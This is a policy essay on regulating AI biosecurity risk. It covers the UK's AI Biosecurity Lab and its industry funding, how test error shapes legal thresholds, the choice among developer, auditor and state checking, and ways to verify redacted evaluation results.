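The UK has put more effort into building expertise than into passing laws on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models but has no regulation to enforce. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates such models. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it.

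The same package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit organisation with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will also take part.

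The lab has less money to spend than its headline total of £300 million. OpenAI's £100 million consists of computing and model credits, and Anthropic's contribution of up to £100 million consists of model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of this is cash. The lab can't use model credits to pay a virologist or buy a sequencing machine. Stan also notes that the announcement didn't specify a director, a site, a start date or the number of years the public money has to last.

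There are good reasons to involve the companies. Researchers designing treatments need the strongest biological models, and the public versions block much of that work. The companies can provide less restricted versions and engineers who know how to use them. Without their help, a lab might spend public money on worse tools.

The concern about independence is also serious. Up to two-thirds of the announced support comes from two companies whose products create part of the risk. Their credits encourage the lab to build its methods around those products, which would make them hard to replace. People also move between government and industry. Matt Clifford, who praised the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Sceptical members of the public will notice such connections, though this one doesn't show that anyone acted improperly.

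The conflict is fairly mild while the lab works on disease detection and vaccines, because that work doesn't require it to judge OpenAI or Anthropic. It would become much more serious if ministers asked the lab whether those companies' models were safe. The AI Security Institute is better placed to answer that question. The lab could protect itself by publishing the terms of each contribution, keeping the right to publish unwelcome results, and spending some of its public money on models from other developers. The government has promised a scientific advisory committee, which could oversee these measures if its members had no financial ties to the companies.

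### How errors in tests become errors in rules

Before regulators can use evidence in a rule, someone has to turn the evidence into a threshold. A threshold that is too low burdens harmless models and the scientists who need them, while one that is too high misses dangerous models.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 models and 20 are dangerous. Each harmless model has a true ability of 40 and each dangerous one has a true ability of 60, but the test is imprecise, so scores are spread around those values in a bell curve. The threshold that minimises the expected cost is

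$$t^* = \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_1-\mu_0}\,\ln\frac{\pi L}{(1-\pi)\,C}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the two ability levels, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the test's errors, and $\pi$ is the share of models that are dangerous. $L$ is the cost of missing a dangerous model and $C$ is the cost of restricting a harmless one. If $L$ is 20 times $C$, the best threshold is about 42 when $\sigma$ is 10, and about 48 when $\sigma$ is 5.

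| Test and threshold | Harmless models restricted (of 80) | Dangerous models missed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise test, threshold 60 | 2 | 10 |
| Imprecise test, threshold 50 | 13 | 3 |
| Imprecise test, threshold 42 | 34 | 0.7 |
| More precise test, threshold 48 | 4 | 0.2 |

With the imprecise test, a regulator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, while the better test reduces both. The better test also justifies a less cautious threshold, which spares most of the harmless models. Medical researchers therefore have as much to gain from accurate assessment as people who worry about weapons. The EU's code reflects this shared interest by encouraging methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

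The thresholds in actual laws often measure something only loosely connected with biology. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years. California's threshold is ten times higher, at $10^{26}$, and applies only to models that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A specialised biological design tool could be worrying and still fall outside both rules.

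Revenue is an even weaker guide to danger. A California developer that earns less than $500 million must publish basic facts about a new frontier model, but it doesn't have to summarise the model's catastrophic risks. The legislature had a good reason to exempt small firms, and it acknowledged that they might pose serious risks later. An exemption based on revenue seems hard to justify for open-weight models already close to the frontier, because nobody can recall them if releasing them turns out to be a mistake.

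Regulators could use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which models need closer attention. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, proposes combining measures of capability with safety benchmarks and keeping the most expensive evaluations for the models that need them. It also considers the available safety benchmarks immature, which is a strong reason not to write a particular score into law. A threshold of 50 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test might have seemed strict in early 2025, but by late 2026 many leading models would have exceeded it, and their scores would not have shown which of them helped a novice.

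Mistakes in law last longer than mistakes in a classifier. Anthropic reduced the number of wrongly redirected biology questions within about two months of releasing Fable 5, while a legislature may need years to change a figure in a statute. It makes more sense for the law to state the required outcome and for a technical body to update the tests on a fixed schedule and publish its reasons.

### Who should do the checking

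The choice is usually among the developer, a private auditor and the state. Each has a different weakness.

| | Expertise | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Best knowledge of the model, but may lack specialists in weapons | Weakest, since the developer benefits from release | Few people see dangerous results, but outsiders can't check them |
| Private audit | Can recruit specialists and compare several companies | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Needs secure facilities, and may lack classified information |
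| State testing | Can use intelligence and defence scientists, but has trouble matching industry pay | No direct income from the developer, though politicians may want to attract the industry | Best suited to classified work, but the public may learn least |

The Belfer Center prefers private auditors under government control. It adapts a proposal by the economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Government would choose the outcomes it wanted, such as strong protection against biological misuse, and license private firms to enforce them. Those firms could test models, set requirements and impose fines, and government experts would judge their performance. Because developers would have to buy the service, investors would have a reason to fund auditing firms.

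Auditors who depend on developers for business may try to please them. The Belfer Center compares such auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which depended on the firms whose products they rated. It therefore wants developers to fund the system without choosing their auditors or paying them directly. It also wants good salaries for auditors and limits on their taking jobs at companies they have inspected.

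The rule about who chooses the auditor may be the most valuable of these. Suppose five auditing firms each have an independent 20 percent chance of approving an inadequate assessment. If an official assigns one of them, the chance of approval is 20 percent. If the developer can consult all five and hire one that would approve, the chance is about 67 percent ($1-0.8^5$). Illinois requires auditors to be independent but lets developers hire them, so much will depend on how the state defines and enforces independence.

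The Belfer Center thinks direct government regulation would be slower and short of experts. The Center may be too pessimistic about recruiting experts. The lead drafters of the EU's safety chapter note that Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying unusually high salaries and hiring quickly. A government can hire some specialists if it is willing to change its pay rules, but it would still struggle to find enough for every model because the same few people are in demand everywhere.

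Laws could also require developers to carry liability insurance, and insurers could then charge less to those with better safeguards. But insurers need to estimate how likely a claim is, and forecasters disagree far too widely about the chance of a human-caused epidemic to provide that estimate. Premiums for biological weapons risk would therefore be mostly guesswork, though insurance may work for smaller and more frequent harms.

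Dividing the work among developers, private auditors and state scientists seems best for biology. Developers should test throughout training because nobody else can do it as early or as cheaply. Assigned private auditors could check the methods and the record of decisions. State scientists could concentrate on the few models and tests that involve classified knowledge, and have the legal power to delay a release when the result is bad. This would cost more than relying on any one group, but each group would be more likely to have its errors caught by another.

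### Checking results that nobody can publish

Regulators can verify that a model gave a dangerous answer without publishing it, usually by limiting how much of the evidence each audience sees. Under the EU's code, a developer gives the AI Office a full report, removing only what national security law requires. The developer also publishes a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. California also allows redactions, but the developer has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years, so investigators could later compare the two versions.

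A full report can still be wrong, so whoever checks it needs to see some of the underlying test data. The code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires at least five randomly chosen examples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five examples are enough to show what a test looked like, but too few to check the marking reliably. If a developer had marked 10 percent of the answers wrongly, five random examples would have only a 41 percent chance of including an error ($1-0.9^5$). An auditor would need 29 examples for a 95 percent chance. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and it should do so when a biological result is borderline.

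It is better still for independent biologists to repeat the test. They could run a secret set of questions on the model in a secure room and publish only the score, the margin of error and whether they agreed with the developer. They could also test with harmless substitutes, as Dyno Therapeutics' RNA challenge did, and publish more of the method. The substitute has to resemble the dangerous task closely enough for the result to be informative, and only people who know both tasks can judge whether it does.

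Cryptography can reveal later changes to the record. Before testing, a developer could put its questions, marking rules and threshold in a file and run it through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. It would publish the string and keep the file secret. The file should include random text so that nobody can work out its contents by guessing. An inspector could later run the file through the function and check that the string matches, since changing even one word would produce a different string. A match would prove that the company didn't move the threshold after seeing the score, but not that the threshold was sensible.

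Regulators depend heavily on employees to learn about tests that a company ran and never mentioned, because none of these methods reveals them. California protects staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee who knows that the company left a worrying biological result out of the report can tell an official without making the result public.
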